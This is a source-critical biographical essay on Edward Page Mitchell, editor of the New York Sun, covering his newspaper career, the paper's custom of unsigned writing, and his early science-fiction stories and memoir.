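# Edward Page Mitchell: New York Sun editor and writer of unsigned fiction

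## From Bowdoin College to editor-in-chief of the Sun

Edward Page Mitchell (1852–1927) was an American newspaper editor and short-story writer. He worked for about fifty years on the Sun, a New York daily that ran from 1833 to 1950, starting as an editorial writer and becoming editor-in-chief. In the 1870s and 1880s he also wrote about thirty stories of machines, ghosts, time travel and invisibility, most of which the Sun printed without his name.

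*The Story of the Sun* (O'Brien, 1918) traces the paper from its first issue to its purchase by the publisher Frank Munsey in 1916. Frank O'Brien had learned his trade at the Sun and worked from its files, and Mitchell, by then the editor, wrote the book's introduction. The book is therefore a good source on dates and office routine but a weak one for judging Mitchell's ability.

According to O'Brien, Benjamin Day, a 23-year-old printer with no capital, started the Sun on September 3, 1833, mainly to bring work to his press. He sold it for a cent when the established New York papers cost six. Two years later the Sun ran a long report of life on the Moon, which gave it the largest circulation in the world, and in 1844 it ran Edgar Allan Poe's story of a balloon voyage across the Atlantic. Both were hoaxes, invented accounts printed as true reports.

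### Maine and Boston

Mitchell came from Bath, Maine, and graduated from Bowdoin College, also in Maine, in 1871. His science teachers there were the botanist George Lincoln Goodale, who went on to Harvard, and Cyrus Fogg Brackett, who went on to Princeton. In *Memoirs of an editor* (1924), Mitchell credited them with "the little I ever learned" of the natural and physical sciences. He may have been modest about how much he learned, but his scientific training seems to have ended with his degree.

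Mitchell's first newspaper jobs were in New England. Between 1871 and 1874 he was in Bath, at the Lewiston Journal in Maine and at the Boston Daily Advertiser, according to *Edward Page Mitchell papers*, Bowdoin College Library's guide to an archive of his letters and scrapbooks.

At Lewiston he worked under Frank Dingley, who edited the Journal for fifty-seven years. Its successor, Maine's Sun Journal, which has no connection with the New York Sun, has collected Mitchell's recollections of Dingley. "He would cheerfully walk miles in mud, if necessary, to capture an item," Mitchell wrote, and the item might matter to nobody but Dingley. The job trained Mitchell to gather small local facts, and he later defended attention to such details as a principle.

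In Boston he met Edward Everett Hale, who wrote "The Man Without a Country" and "The Brick Moon", a tale about an artificial satellite that lets sailors find their longitude. Open Letters Monthly's *Memoirs of an Editor!*, a review of the 1924 book, describes Hale as then the head of the Daily Advertiser and quotes Mitchell on their first meeting. The city desk had sent the young reporter to a reception for Lucretia Mott, the veteran campaigner against slavery and for women's rights. He was glad to have seen her, but he recalled that nothing in the history of either cause could then compete in his mind with the invention of "the heavenly contrivance for ascertaining longitude". He also noticed that Hale was untidy and impossible to imagine well dressed.

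Mitchell also first saw a Sun reporter in Boston. While covering a funeral, he asked another correspondent about a lofty figure up ahead. The correspondent told him it was Tom Cook of the Sun, who would be riding with the driver if he were not out to interview every pall-bearer. Mitchell thought he had not heard of the Sun until then, "in my provincial ignorance". He added that the sight "was not delectable" to a reporter from the newspaper of Harvard and Beacon Hill.

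The sources disagree on where Mitchell was when the Sun hired him. Bowdoin's guide lists Lewiston before Boston and ends his New England years in 1874. O'Brien writes that Charles A. Dana, the Sun's editor, attracted him from the Lewiston Journal in 1875. An obituary reproduced by the Pulitzer Prizes, on whose board Mitchell later sat, says he won his place by writing letters to Dana from his home in Bath. These accounts are compatible if he returned to Maine after Boston, worked for the Lewiston Journal and wrote to Dana on the side. The Sun had already printed his ghost story "Back from that Bourne", which led to his job there. O'Brien dates his arrival on the editorial staff to October 1, 1875, when he was twenty-three. The obituary calls his starting pay of $50 a week fabulous; Dana had once earned the same at the New York Tribune.

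### How Dana's Sun worked

Dana had been managing editor of the Tribune, the first man to hold that title on a New York paper, and had reported on the Union armies for the War Department during the Civil War. He took over the Sun on January 25, 1868, when by his estimate it sold 50,000 to 60,000 copies a day. Daily sales reached 100,000 in 1871 and 120,000 in March 1875, the year Mitchell came. The paper ran four pages a day.

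The Sun's staff worked on the third floor of an old brick building at Nassau and Frankfort Streets, where a partition separated the news and editorial sides. A managing editor ran the reporters and the desks that handled their copy, while Dana and a handful of editorial writers produced the opinion page. Mitchell belonged to the editorial side for his whole career, so his later title of editor did not mean that he ran the news.

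O'Brien took his description of Dana's room from Mitchell, who had spent hours there almost daily for twenty years. It held a black walnut desk-table, a leather-covered chair, two rickety wooden chairs for visitors, a big pair of shears, and a window-seat heaped with other newspapers marked in blue pencil. A stuffed owl sat on the revolving bookcase because someone had once given it to Dana and nobody had moved it. For years a chart of every state's divorce laws hung on the best stretch of wall for no reason. To Mitchell, the room showed that Dana did not care about appearances. He had no use for the mystery and strain that people expected of a great editor. Mitchell wrote that Dana would no more have acted the part than have put on a conical hat and a black robe with stars to receive a visitor.

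Dana spent only a small part of his day dictating his own articles to a stenographer, although many readers believed he wrote the whole opinion page. He hired knowledgeable people, let them write, read the result and usually approved it. The editorials covered much more than politics, since not every reader wanted columns about the Whisky Ring, a tax fraud under President Grant. An editorial writer might discuss the identification of Mount Sinai, the earnings of Charles Dickens or the murder of a French count. Some of the writers rarely came to the office. William O. Bartlett was a lawyer with rooms on the floor below, and James Pike sent in most of his articles from Washington.

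None of them signed their work. "Names of writers meant nothing to Dana," O'Brien wrote approvingly. Dana sent back dull articles by celebrities and might spend half an hour on a poem by an unknown. Editorials also went unsigned because they gave the newspaper's opinion and did not commit the writer to it. The clearest case is John Swinton, whose position would have looked absurd if he had signed his articles. He wrote conservative articles for the Sun during the day and made socialist speeches in the evening, sometimes against Dana, and cheerfully told Dana about them the next morning.

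Anonymity at the Sun was customary but not universal. Mayo Hazeltine's book reviews carried his initials, which readers across the English-speaking world knew, but editorial writers never signed their work. The public credited Dana with the line "No king, no clown, to rule this town!", which Bartlett had written. In 1918 O'Brien, even with the files in front of him, found it hard to say with certainty which editorials were Dana's, which Bartlett's and which Mitchell's. He blamed this less on the lapse of time than on Dana's influence over everything on the page. His difficulty is a reason for caution in attributing any unsigned Sun piece by style alone.

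O'Brien estimated that Mitchell had written twenty thousand articles by 1918, or about nine a week for forty-two years. They ranged from a definition of "mugwump" to a President's powers under the Constitution. About three hundred were small humorous or fanciful sketches, such as one of Mark Twain in an observatory with a boat-hook to fend off a comet. Mitchell went to Vermont to expose a séance by the Eddy Brothers, and to Madison Square to check on George Francis Train's plan to become dictator of the world on a diet of peanuts. Dana also encouraged his staff to write fiction, and O'Brien credited Mitchell with at least twenty short stories in the paper. An opinion writer on the Sun could therefore write a report, a joke or a short story in the same week, all unsigned.

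Mitchell still held this view of what a newspaper is for in 1916, when he spoke to students at the Pulitzer School of Journalism on "The Newspaper Value of Non-Essentials". He argued that some people care as much about "What Is the Best Ghost in Fiction?" or "Do the Angels Play Football?" as others do about a conference of the great powers. But he objected to knowing falsehood in the news, and said in another talk that the "yellow" press would knowingly print an interesting misstatement while "white" journalism would not. He did not explain how that rule applied to a ghost story laid out like a news report.

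### "Is There a Santa Claus?"

Mitchell did not write the best-known article of his time at the Sun, the editorial containing the line "Yes, Virginia, there is a Santa Claus". It appeared on September 21, 1897, in reply to Virginia O'Hanlon, who had written that summer, just after turning eight, to ask whether Santa Claus existed. Campbell (2009), in *Recalling Francis P. Church*, points out that the paper gave the piece little prominence, placing it in the third of three columns of editorials, below seven other pieces, including one on the chainless bicycle. Media Myth Alert's *getting it right about a timeless newspaper editorial* (2020) adds that Virginia recalled, in a talk in the late 1950s, looking for an answer every day before giving up and forgetting about it.

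The author was Francis Pharcellus Church, a reserved man of fifty-eight who had written editorials for the Sun for years. Campbell cites a friend who often guessed that a piece was Church's but never got him to admit it. The Sun identified him only after his death in April 1906, in a note about its decision "to violate custom". O'Brien knew of no other editorial writer for whom the paper had broken this custom.

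In his memoir, Mitchell recalled that when he suggested a reply, Church "bristled and pooh-poohed at the subject", then took the letter and turned to his desk "with an air of resignation". The memoir, published twenty-seven years after the event and eighteen years after Church's death, is the only source for this scene, though popular retellings repeat it as fact. The 1906 note confirms who wrote the editorial but not who asked for it. O'Brien reprinted the whole text in 1918, in a book that Mitchell introduced, and told the story of its authorship without mentioning any assignment or reluctance. None of this makes the scene unlikely. Dana was in his last illness that summer, and Mitchell was used to directing the editorial page in his absence, so a letter like Virginia's would naturally have come to Mitchell. Church's reluctance is harder to confirm, since he and Mitchell were the only likely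 witnesses to it.

### When Mitchell became editor

Dana died on October 17, 1897, less than four weeks after the Santa Claus editorial. Some years earlier he had told Mitchell, then his chief editorial writer, that he wanted two lines in the paper when he died, and the Sun announced his death in ten words.

Reference works disagree about when Mitchell became editor-in-chief and how long he held the post. In a common account, he succeeded Dana in 1897. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Mitchell, Edward Page* lists him as editor-in-chief from 1903 to 1920. Bowdoin College Library describes him as editor-in-chief "for 50 years after succeeding Charles A. Dana". O'Brien's chapters on the paper's later owners give the dates needed to resolve the disagreement.

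| Period | In control of the Sun | Editor |
|---|---|---|
| January 1868 – October 1897 | Charles A. Dana | Charles A. Dana |
| Late 1897 – February 1902 | Paul Dana, his son | Paul Dana |
| February 1902 – November 1909 | William Laffan | Paul Dana until 1903; Mitchell from July 20, 1903 |
| November 1909 – December 1911 | The company's trustees, with Mitchell as president | Mitchell |
| December 1911 – June 1916 | William Reick | Mitchell |
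| From June 1916 | Frank Munsey | Mitchell |

Mitchell became editor-in-chief of the Sun on July 20, 1903. The company's trustees had made Paul Dana editor shortly after his father's death, and he kept the post for almost six years. The Sun had once stated that Laffan gained control in 1900, but Paul Dana wrote in 1918 to insist that he had not sold his shares until 1902. This dispute does not affect the date of Mitchell's appointment.

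The 1897 version still has some support. O'Brien wrote that on Dana's death Mitchell "was left to form the Sun's policies" as he had done during Dana's absences. If that is right, Mitchell ran the opinion page for years before he received the title under Laffan, who delegated nearly all his editorial powers to him. A careful account would say that he took over the work in 1897 and the office in 1903.

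Bowdoin's figure of fifty years cannot be right, because Mitchell died in January 1927, twenty-nine years after Dana. Fifty years is roughly the length of Mitchell's whole service on the paper, which is easy to confuse with his time in charge. O'Brien came close to the same confusion in 1918, when he put Mitchell's editorial work at over four decades by counting his years as Dana's assistant together with his years in charge.

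Mitchell certainly edited the paper from 1903 until at least 1918, but it is less clear when his editorship ended. The Encyclopedia's closing date may reflect the changes of 1920, when Munsey shut the Evening Sun and turned the Sun into an afternoon paper. The Pulitzer Prizes' list of board members still gives his job as editor-in-chief in 1925, but this is weak evidence because the title may only record the post he was known for.

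When Laffan died in 1909, the trustees asked Mitchell to run the business as well, and he was president of the corporation for a little over two years. O'Brien reports that he preferred the literary side. He was able to return to it when Reick bought the Sun in December 1911, and he remained head of the editorial department when Munsey merged the Sun with another of his papers, the New York Press, in July 1916.

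### What gives a newspaper its character

Mitchell set out his theory of newspapers in the introduction he wrote for O'Brien in 1918. He began with the idea that a newspaper may be more than the sum of its parts. Readers, he observed, treat it as a person, praising or blaming its character while knowing and caring little about who produces it. The staff also treat it as a person, he wrote, as a crew does a ship. They know how much each of them affects the others, and they also feel the influence of something that was "there before they came and will be there after they go".

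He called that something accumulated tradition. In his view, each generation of workers leaves behind methods, tricks of the trade and a certain cast of imagination, and these last whether or not anyone remembers who introduced them. This is how a newspaper can change its staff, owner and fashions and still be recognisably itself. He thought newspapermen admired the Sun for its originality, its sound method and perhaps its chronic indifference to old conventions about what counts as important news.

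This amounts to a defence of unsigned work. If a paper's character belongs to the institution, a signature credits one person with what many people made. But this view is hard to square with Mitchell's article in McClure's Magazine in October 1894, when Dana was still in charge. It attributed "many, if not most" of the broad changes in American journalism over twenty-five years to Dana's personal invention. By 1918 the Sun had outlived Dana by two decades and changed control four times, so Mitchell had good reason to hold that its character did not depend on any one man. He may have been right both times, if an editor's habits can become a paper's tradition. The 1918 essay asserts that such habits persist, but offers no evidence beyond the Sun's own survival.

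### Honours and retirement

Mitchell received honorary degrees from Bowdoin in 1906 and Columbia University in 1919. He was a Bowdoin overseer from 1917 until his death. He also served on the board of the Pulitzer Prizes, which list him as still a member in 1926. Joseph Pulitzer, who endowed the prizes, had worked for Dana and later became his rival. According to the obituary that the Prizes reproduce, Mitchell's salary rose from $50 a week to $20,000 a year by the end of his career. He married twice and had five sons. He retired in 1926 and died of a cerebral hemorrhage in New London, Connecticut, on January 22, 1927, aged seventy-four.

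## Stories of machines, ghosts and the future, 1874–1886

The usual list of Mitchell's short stories has thirty entries, from "The Tachypomp" in March 1874 to "The Shadow on the Fancher Twins" on January 17, 1886. All but the first appeared in the Sun. Thirteen came out between 1877 and 1879, in his first years on the editorial staff. The stories' subjects include a cactus that fills itself with hydrogen and flies, a dead man's soul that moves into his twin, and a schooner so treacherous that her captain renames her Judas Iscariot. "The Crystal Man" is about an invisible man, and "The Clock That Went Backward" is about time travel.

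The Sun took two stories from Mitchell before it hired him in October 1875, and ran them on a Saturday and a Thursday. The other twenty-seven appeared on Sundays, so fiction seems to have become his contribution to the Sunday paper, in addition to his editorials.

### "The Tachypomp"

In 1872, when Mitchell was twenty, he was riding a train between Bowdoin and Bath when a hot cinder from the engine flew through the window and struck his left eye. Doctors spent several weeks trying to restore its sight. Then the uninjured right eye also went blind, a reaction known as sympathetic ophthalmia, leaving him unable to see at all for a time. The left eye eventually healed, but the right did not, and surgeons later replaced it with a glass one. He wrote "The Tachypomp" while recovering from that operation. The story is about trains but does not allude to the accident.

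Its narrator, Tom Furnace, is the one bad mathematician in a class of seventy-one, and he loves his professor's daughter, Abscissa Surd. (An abscissa is a point's horizontal coordinate, and a surd is an irrational root.) Professor Surd will consent to the marriage only if Furnace performs a mathematical feat. The professor first proposes squaring the circle, withdraws it as too easy, suggests perpetual motion, and settles on infinite speed. Furnace must prove the principle mathematically and approach it in practice, at sixty miles a minute.

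Furnace turns to his tutor, Jean Marie Rivarol, a penniless Alsatian who drinks diluted nitric acid and drops his creditors down a shaft through the centre of the Earth. Rivarol found the shaft while digging in his landlady's cellar to bury a cat, and a coal-hod he dropped into it came back two and a quarter hours later. Mitchell correctly describes the motion as a swing that shrinks until the object rests at the centre, but his time is too long, since the round trip through an Earth of uniform density would take about 84 minutes.

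Rivarol starts with a passenger who walks forward at four miles an hour on a train doing thirty, and so passes the telegraph poles at thirty-four. He replaces the walker with a small engine on rails along the top of the train, then replaces the engine with more trains. The finished machine, the tachypomp, is a stack of eight cars on two miles of straight track. The lowest is a mile and three-quarters long, each car above it is a quarter of a mile shorter, and the eighth is a short passenger car. Magnetic engines drive each car over the one beneath it at a mile a minute, so in fifteen seconds each car gains a quarter of a mile and the passengers cover the whole two miles.

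Rivarol then doubles the number of cars and halves the distance each must go:

| Cars | Distance each car moves | Time for two miles | Speed of the top car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/4 mile | 15 seconds | 480 mph |
| 16 | 1/8 mile | 7.5 seconds | 960 mph |
| 32 | 1/16 mile | 3.75 seconds | 1,920 mph |
| 64 | 1/32 mile | 1.875 seconds | 3,840 mph |

With n cars the speed is 60n miles an hour. Some explanations of the device use 40 miles an hour for each train, which gives 40n, but Mitchell's figure is a mile a minute. Sixty cars would exactly meet the professor's practical test, and an infinite number would give him his infinite speed.

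The scheme is impractical because the cars start and stop instantly, so the passengers would hit the buffers at 480 miles an hour, and because air resistance rises with the square of the speed. A physicist in 1874 could have pointed this out but knew of no law that ruled out the principle. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity supplied one in 1905. Under that theory, if a car moves at speed v along another car that is itself moving at speed u, its speed over the ground is (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²), where c is the speed of light, rather than u + v. For eight cars the difference is less than a billionth of a mile an hour. By Rivarol's arithmetic, the top car would reach the speed of light with about 11.2 million cars. By Einstein's formula, it would be moving at only 76 percent of that speed, and no number of additional cars would bring it to the speed of light.

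The story also has an early use of the word "android". Rivarol keeps a half-built android in a closet. It can already do fractions and write sonnets, and he hopes to teach it the philosophy of Auguste Comte. He justifies the project by predicting that science will reduce mental action to laws as definite as those of physics. Mitchell doesn't develop the idea further here, but he based a whole story on it five years later.

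Furnace rushes off to raise the money, falls through Rivarol's trapdoor and wakes on Professor Surd's floor. He has dreamed everything since he sat down to wait for the professor. Surd has meanwhile learned that Furnace is the son of an old friend, and he consents to the marriage without requiring any mathematics. Furnace concludes that he still "can see no reason why the Tachypomp should not have succeeded."

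Sources disagree about where the story first appeared, but the best evidence points to Scribner's Monthly for March 1874. A footnote to the reprint in *Stories by American Authors, Volume 5* (James, Millet and colleagues), an anthology published only ten years later, gives that date. The magazine credited Mitchell in its contents list for the volume, and he recalled in his memoir that he had sent the story there. *Tales of Science* (Mitchell, 2023), an online edition, gives the April issue instead. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists the story as an anonymous piece in the Sun of January 1874, and another online edition, *The Tachypomp and Other Stories* (Mitchell, 2006), also assigns it to the Sun. Nobody has found it there, but the mistake is easy to make because every other story on the list did appear in the Sun.

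### "Back from that Bourne"

The Sun printed "Back from that Bourne" on December 19, 1874. The title comes from Hamlet's description of death as a country "from whose bourn no traveller returns", but the rest looks like news. The headlines, which *Collected Stories* (Mitchell, 2006) preserves, include "a materialized spirit that will not go back". An editorial note then introduces a private letter from a man well known in business. The note places Pocock Island seventeen miles off the coast of Maine, with 311 inhabitants, and adds that Ulysses Grant carried it by three votes in 1872. The editor regrets that he has been unable to establish any other facts independently.

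According to the letter, a drunken fisherman named John Newbegin died on the island in April 1870, and his neighbours buried him. In August 1874 a gale drove a yacht club into the harbour. One of the yachtsmen, a well-known medium, held a séance in the schoolhouse, using a wood closet as his cabinet. The first spirit to come out was an Indian chief who objected to the government's Indian policy. Somebody's aunt, a child, a French-Canadian and the first governor of Maine followed, and all of them went back in. Newbegin came last, in rubber boots and carrying a dead fish. He turned up the lamp, sat down in the teacher's chair and said he was staying, so they might as well untie the medium.

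In the rest of the letter, Newbegin gives up drink, goes into the fish-oil business, threatens to sue his old partner for his share in two schooners and plans to run for the legislature. The islanders get used to him, although they hesitate to accept his long-term promissory notes. Some of them propose digging up his body to settle the matter but drop the idea out of respect for his feelings. The letter-writer ends by wondering what will become of law, religion and political economy if the dead begin to immigrate in large numbers.

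The story's target is the Eddy brothers, whose séances in Chittenden, Vermont, Mitchell also went to expose. The letter-writer reminds his friend of their visit there and argues that anyone who accepted the spirits at Chittenden has no grounds for objecting to Newbegin. If a spirit can come back in flesh and blood for an evening, it can also stay and have debts and opinions like anyone else. Mitchell grants the Eddys' claim and follows it until it becomes ridiculous, without ever arguing that they were frauds.

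This story gave Mitchell his opening at the Sun, but he did not join the staff until more than nine months later. Before Dana hired him, the paper printed a second story of his, "The Story of the Deluge", on April 29, 1875.

### "The Ablest Man in the World"

Rivarol's idea of a mechanical mind returns in "The Ablest Man in the World", which the Sun ran unsigned on page two on May 4, 1879. *Stories by American Authors, Volume X* (Janvier, Mitchell and colleagues), published in 1884, credits the story to E. P. Mitchell. It opens in July 1878 at Baden-Baden, a German spa, while the great powers were settling peace terms between Russia and Turkey. The hero, Fisher, is not a doctor, and the only science he claims to know is draw poker. Reference works sometimes call him Dr. Fisher, a title he gets in the story from the compiler of the official visitor list because he wears spectacles.

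The mistake brings him to the bedside of Baron Savitch, a brilliant young Russian diplomat in terrible pain. Fisher gives him half a tumbler of bourbon. The baron revives, turns white, clutches his head and orders Fisher to unscrew the top of it. His black skullcap covers a dome of polished silver. Before Fisher can unscrew it, the baron's physician, Dr. Rapperschwyll, bursts in and pushes him out of the room. Fisher later corners the doctor on top of a ruined tower, kicks away the ladder and bluffs him into explaining.

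Rapperschwyll trained as a watchmaker near Zurich and studied the calculating machines of Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed cogwheel engines to compute tables. He explains that Babbage's machine took in figures and gave out figures. Since cause and effect are as fixed as arithmetic, he reasons, a better machine could take in facts and give out conclusions that were always true. He had also seen birds and small animals survive the removal of most of the brain, and he believed a human body could too. From history he had concluded that a genius stands only slightly above ordinary able people, as the famous Alps rise only a little above their neighbours. Napoleon's small advantage was enough to overrun Europe, so a man with a somewhat larger one could rule the world. Savitch was an eleven-year-old boy in a Moscow institution, who had never seen, heard or spoken, when Rapperschwyll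 took him some twenty years earlier and replaced his brain with the machine.

Edgar Allan Poe had drawn the opposite conclusion from Babbage's work in his 1836 essay "Maelzel's Chess-Player", about a supposed chess-playing automaton. Poe reasoned that a machine could do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the last. In chess no move necessarily follows from another, so he concluded that a human mind must be directing the automaton. Mitchell may not have known the essay, but his story depends on rejecting Poe's distinction, which Rapperschwyll does by asserting that all sound reasoning is like arithmetic.

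Fisher fears a being who reasons perfectly and has, he supposes, a "system of cog-gear" where other people have a moral sense. He isn't worried that the machine will break down or make mistakes. He expects it to gain power over people who reason badly, and to be admired by them as it rises. In Paris, he finds Savitch holding hands with Bella Ward, an American engaged to Fisher's best friend. "Marry a Machine!" he thinks. He cannot warn her because he has promised Rapperschwyll to keep the secret for as long as the baron exists, so he decides that the world needs a Brutus.

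On the morning the Americans leave for home, Fisher offers Baron Savitch a farewell glass of the same bourbon. When Savitch collapses, Fisher takes him to a bedroom, unscrews the dome, tears out the mechanism and wraps it in a newspaper. He replaces the dome, cap and wig and catches his train. On the voyage he drops the parcel into the Atlantic. He tells Miss Ward that he has preserved the liberties of two continents by throwing Baron Savitch overboard, and she laughs.

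Mitchell leaves room to doubt that Fisher was right. Baron Savitch has been friendly to him, and Fisher admits that the baron's intentions towards Miss Ward may be honourable. Fisher infers that Savitch has no conscience from what he knows about the cogs, not from anything Savitch has done. He deceives and destroys a guest, hoping that heaven will forgive him if he is mistaken. As the parcel sinks, he hears what may be a despairing cry or only a gull.

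Savitch, the supposedly infallible machine, also makes a bad mistake. He knows what the bourbon did to him at Baden-Baden and hesitates, but he drinks it to avoid seeming rude. Mitchell does not explain the lapse. Perhaps the plot needed it, or perhaps Savitch was less of a machine than Fisher believed.

### "The Senator's Daughter"

On July 27, 1879, the Sun printed "The Senator's Daughter," a story set in 1937. It opens on the evening of March 4, the day of a presidential inauguration. Daniel Webster Wanlee, a Chinese American congressman from Los Angeles, goes to the ball at the Capitol to meet Clara Newton, the daughter of a conservative senator from Massachusetts. They are secretly in love. She asks for supper, but he begs her not to eat it.

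Wanlee belongs to the Mongol-Vegetarian party, which holds that every animal has a right to life. He goes further, arguing that no one can say exactly where animal life ends and plant life begins, so uprooting a potato also destroys a fellow creature. When Clara asks how people are supposed to live, he offers her a pill made from the chemical elements of food.

Mitchell fills the background with inventions:

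- Pneumatic carriages carry passengers underground between Washington, New York and Boston.
- A platinum globe heats a room by electricity, and a luminous jet of water lights the Capitol.
- An endless strip of newspaper prints itself in the home, with reports of the ball while the guests are still arriving.
- Music from a Paris conservatoire comes out of the flowers in the Capitol ceiling.
- One food pill supports life for eighteen to twenty-five days.
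- A freezing process suspends life for years.

The social changes are bolder. Chinese Americans vote, sit in Congress and have just run a candidate for president, General Quong, the hero of a battle at Cheyenne. The senator says the sword opened their way to the ballot box. Women at a ball hire professional dancing partners so they don't have to wait for men to ask them. A Twenty-seventh Amendment lets anyone dissatisfied with life suspend it for a while, and unhappy couples use it to get divorced. Mitchell never says whether women can vote, though some summaries of the story include women's suffrage.

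Prejudice has outlasted all of this. Senator Newton will not speak to Wanlee directly and suggests that he marry a cactus. He then turns to a forgotten statute under which a white woman under thirty who promises to marry a Chinese man without her parents' consent may be frozen until she turns thirty. Clara, who has seen an official estimate that her father has less than ten years to live, acts first. She marries Wanlee before dawn, swallows the whole box of pills in the hope of preserving her looks, and has herself frozen under the amendment until it is safe to come out. The statute also declares such marriages void, which Mitchell overlooks and the lawyer accompanying the couple never mentions.

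The story appeared three years before Congress barred Chinese labourers from entering the country. Mitchell makes fun of Wanlee's politics but not of his wish to marry, and he makes the senator, Clara's father, the cruel character. The senator never has to use the law, because the threat of it is enough to make Clara freeze herself.

### News reports, Poe and comic names

In all four stories Mitchell starts from one strange idea and works out its consequences in a deadpan manner. In one, speeds add, so enough trains will go infinitely fast. In another, spirits can return, and one of them eventually sues somebody. Wanlee believes that living things have equal rights, so he gives up meat and then vegetables, and eats pills instead.

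The stories have less in common in form. Only "Back from that Bourne" imitates a news report from start to finish. "The Ablest Man in the World" partly does so, with a narrator who claims to have the facts from his friend Fisher and who mixes real statesmen with invented ones. Nobody could mistake "The Senator's Daughter" for news, because it is set fifty-eight years in the future. But the Sun printed Mitchell's fiction in the same type as its articles without labeling it as fiction, so even the less newslike stories looked like the rest of the paper.

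The Sun already had a tradition of hoaxes, and had published Poe's balloon story thirty years before "Back from that Bourne". Poe strongly influenced Mitchell. The title of "The Facts in the Ratcliff Case", from November 1879, echoes Poe's "The Facts in the Case of M. Valdemar", a story in the form of a medical report. Like Poe, Mitchell makes his stories believable with dull, exact details. He also explains why the reader has not heard of such an astonishing event. The people of Pocock Island kept quiet about Newbegin because they feared the news would hurt sales of their fish oil. In "Exchanging Their Souls", a supposed medical case from 1877, a major new work on physiology omits the cure of an insane prince because the prince had thrown its author out of his hotel room.

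Mitchell also shared Poe's liking for comic names, and one suggestion is that he used them to warn readers that a story was invented. If so, the names should appear in the stories that look like news, where readers most needed the warning.

| Story | Form | Names |
|---|---|---|
| "The Tachypomp" (1874) | Comic magazine tale | Professor Surd, Abscissa, Polyp University |
| "Back from that Bourne" (1874) | News report with headlines | John Hodgdon, John Newbegin |
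| "Exchanging Their Souls" (1877) | News report with headlines | Dr. James Harwood, Prince Michalskovich |
| "The Devilish Rat" (1878) | Tale of a haunted castle | Schloss Schwinkenschwank, Professor Calcarius |
| "The Ablest Man in the World" (1879) | Second-hand account | Fisher, Savitch, Rapperschwyll |
| "The Senator's Daughter" (1879) | Romance set in 1937 | Daniel Webster Wanlee, President Trimbelly |
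| "The Balloon Tree" (1883) | Tall story told in a club | Professor Quakversuch, Lord Bragmuch |

These seven stories show the opposite pattern. The two full imitations of news have the most believable names, apart from a quiet pun in "Newbegin". The silliest names belong to stories that no one would have believed, such as "The Devilish Rat" (reprinted in *Tales of Terror*; Mitchell, 2023), in which twenty-nine ghosts haunt a castle on the Rhine. "The Tachypomp", which appeared in a literary magazine, has more comic names than any of the others. Seven stories out of thirty are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that Mitchell used funny names in farce and avoided them when he wanted to be believed.

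When Mitchell wanted readers to know that a story was a joke, he usually waited until the end to tell them. Furnace's story ends with him waking up. In "The Balloon Tree" a colonel describes how a flying cactus rescued him. After he leaves the club, his supposed companion on the expedition asks, in a bored voice, whether they caught it this time. In "The Case of the Dow Twins" a clergyman reveals that the doctor who tells the story changes the ending to suit his mood. "Back from that Bourne" has no such scene and ends with Newbegin alive and in business on Pocock Island.

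## "Memoirs of an Editor" (1924)

Charles Scribner's Sons published *Memoirs of an Editor: Fifty Years of American Journalism* in the year Mitchell turned seventy-two, while he was still at the Sun. The book has 458 pages, with portraits and facsimiles of documents. It is the only source for several stories about him, including his part in the Santa Claus editorial.

### Contents and arrangement

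The book follows Mitchell's life roughly in order. Its early chapters include "A New England Education", "In Civil War Time" and "The Door to the Composing-Room". He covers these years at length, and on page 92, a fifth of the way through, he is still a reporter in Boston, getting his first look at a man from the Sun. The rest covers his work under Dana and the politics of the period, including the presidencies of Grover Cleveland and Theodore Roosevelt. The Open Letters Monthly review calls the portrait of Dana "long and loving".

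Mitchell divided his chapters into numbered parts, which let him change the subject whenever he liked. The part after the one about the Sun reporter is about John Boyle O'Reilly, an Irish revolutionary who became a writer in Boston. Mitchell starts with O'Reilly's monument there, then goes back to the young man he first knew, who could hardly have imagined it. He recounts O'Reilly's death sentence, his months in English prisons, his transportation to Australia and his escape in 1869, when he crossed the bush to the coast and put to sea in a rowboat. Mitchell saw none of this and remarks that the story is well known.

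### The prince and the knife

Mitchell was eight when his family moved from Maine to New York in 1860. That October, the Prince of Wales drove through the city, and Mitchell watched from a tree with a bowie knife hidden under his clothes. He held the branch with one hand and the knife, through two layers of cloth, with the other. He remembers the band, the escort, the prince bowing from an open carriage and, "if memory serves", the Duke of Newcastle facing him in a plumed hat.

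He then adds background he could not have known as a boy in the tree. He quotes a letter from Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, on the diplomatic purpose of the visit, and the diary of Newcastle's secretary, who thought that Boston had entertained the prince in better taste than New York. For the boy, the great event of the day was getting down without the police noticing the knife. Newcastle got the Garter, he wrote, while he himself lost his "most prized decoration" after showing the knife to the family's furnace-tender, whom he had sworn to secrecy in the coal chute.

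Mitchell gives the prince's age as nineteen, but the prince was about a month short of his nineteenth birthday. This harmless slip suggests that Mitchell looked up documents for the diplomacy and trusted his memory for the rest.

### The draft riots

Three years later the family was living on Fifth Avenue, opposite the reservoir where the New York Public Library now stands. On July 13, 1863, crowds opposed to the Union army draft began several days of rioting. They killed Black New Yorkers and burned an orphanage for Black children just up the avenue. Mitchell, aged eleven, watched from a roof.

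He describes firemen fighting to keep their hoses connected while rioters tried to cut them. Now and then an unguarded hydrant spurted, and the crowd stampeded to avoid a soaking, then cheered and jeered at the firemen. A man in a tattered straw hat on the reservoir terrace spotted a head on the roof and pointed. A hundred faces turned up in the firelight, and the watchers drew back behind the parapet. By midnight the crowd had thinned. Those who stayed tore up fences for bonfires and stopped carriages at Forty-second Street, apparently to rob the passengers.

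The passage has little comedy apart from the mock-military "battlements" of a town house. Mitchell says the crowd had come to burn, plunder and kill any orphans it could catch. From a roof he could see people attacking firemen, but he could not have seen what they meant to do to the children, so he must have drawn partly on what he learned later.

The firelight is harder to explain. The orphanage's managers recorded that the mob arrived at about four in the afternoon, in daylight, and that the staff got more than 200 children out. The fire may have burned into the evening, or Mitchell may have merged several hours in his memory. He places the reservoir correctly.

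His father later moved the family to North Carolina. Mitchell's first published writing was the letters he sent from there to the Bath Times when he was fourteen.

### The perpetual candidate

The comic figures from Mitchell's college years include Daniel Pratt, a travelling lecturer who kept running for president. In Mitchell's story, somebody sets fire to the manuscript of Pratt's "Vocabulary Laboratory" during a speech. Pratt tramples out the flames without changing expression, then tells his audience that his knowledge is worth thousands of millions of dollars to the nation, but that all the railroad presidents together have paid him a dollar and a half.

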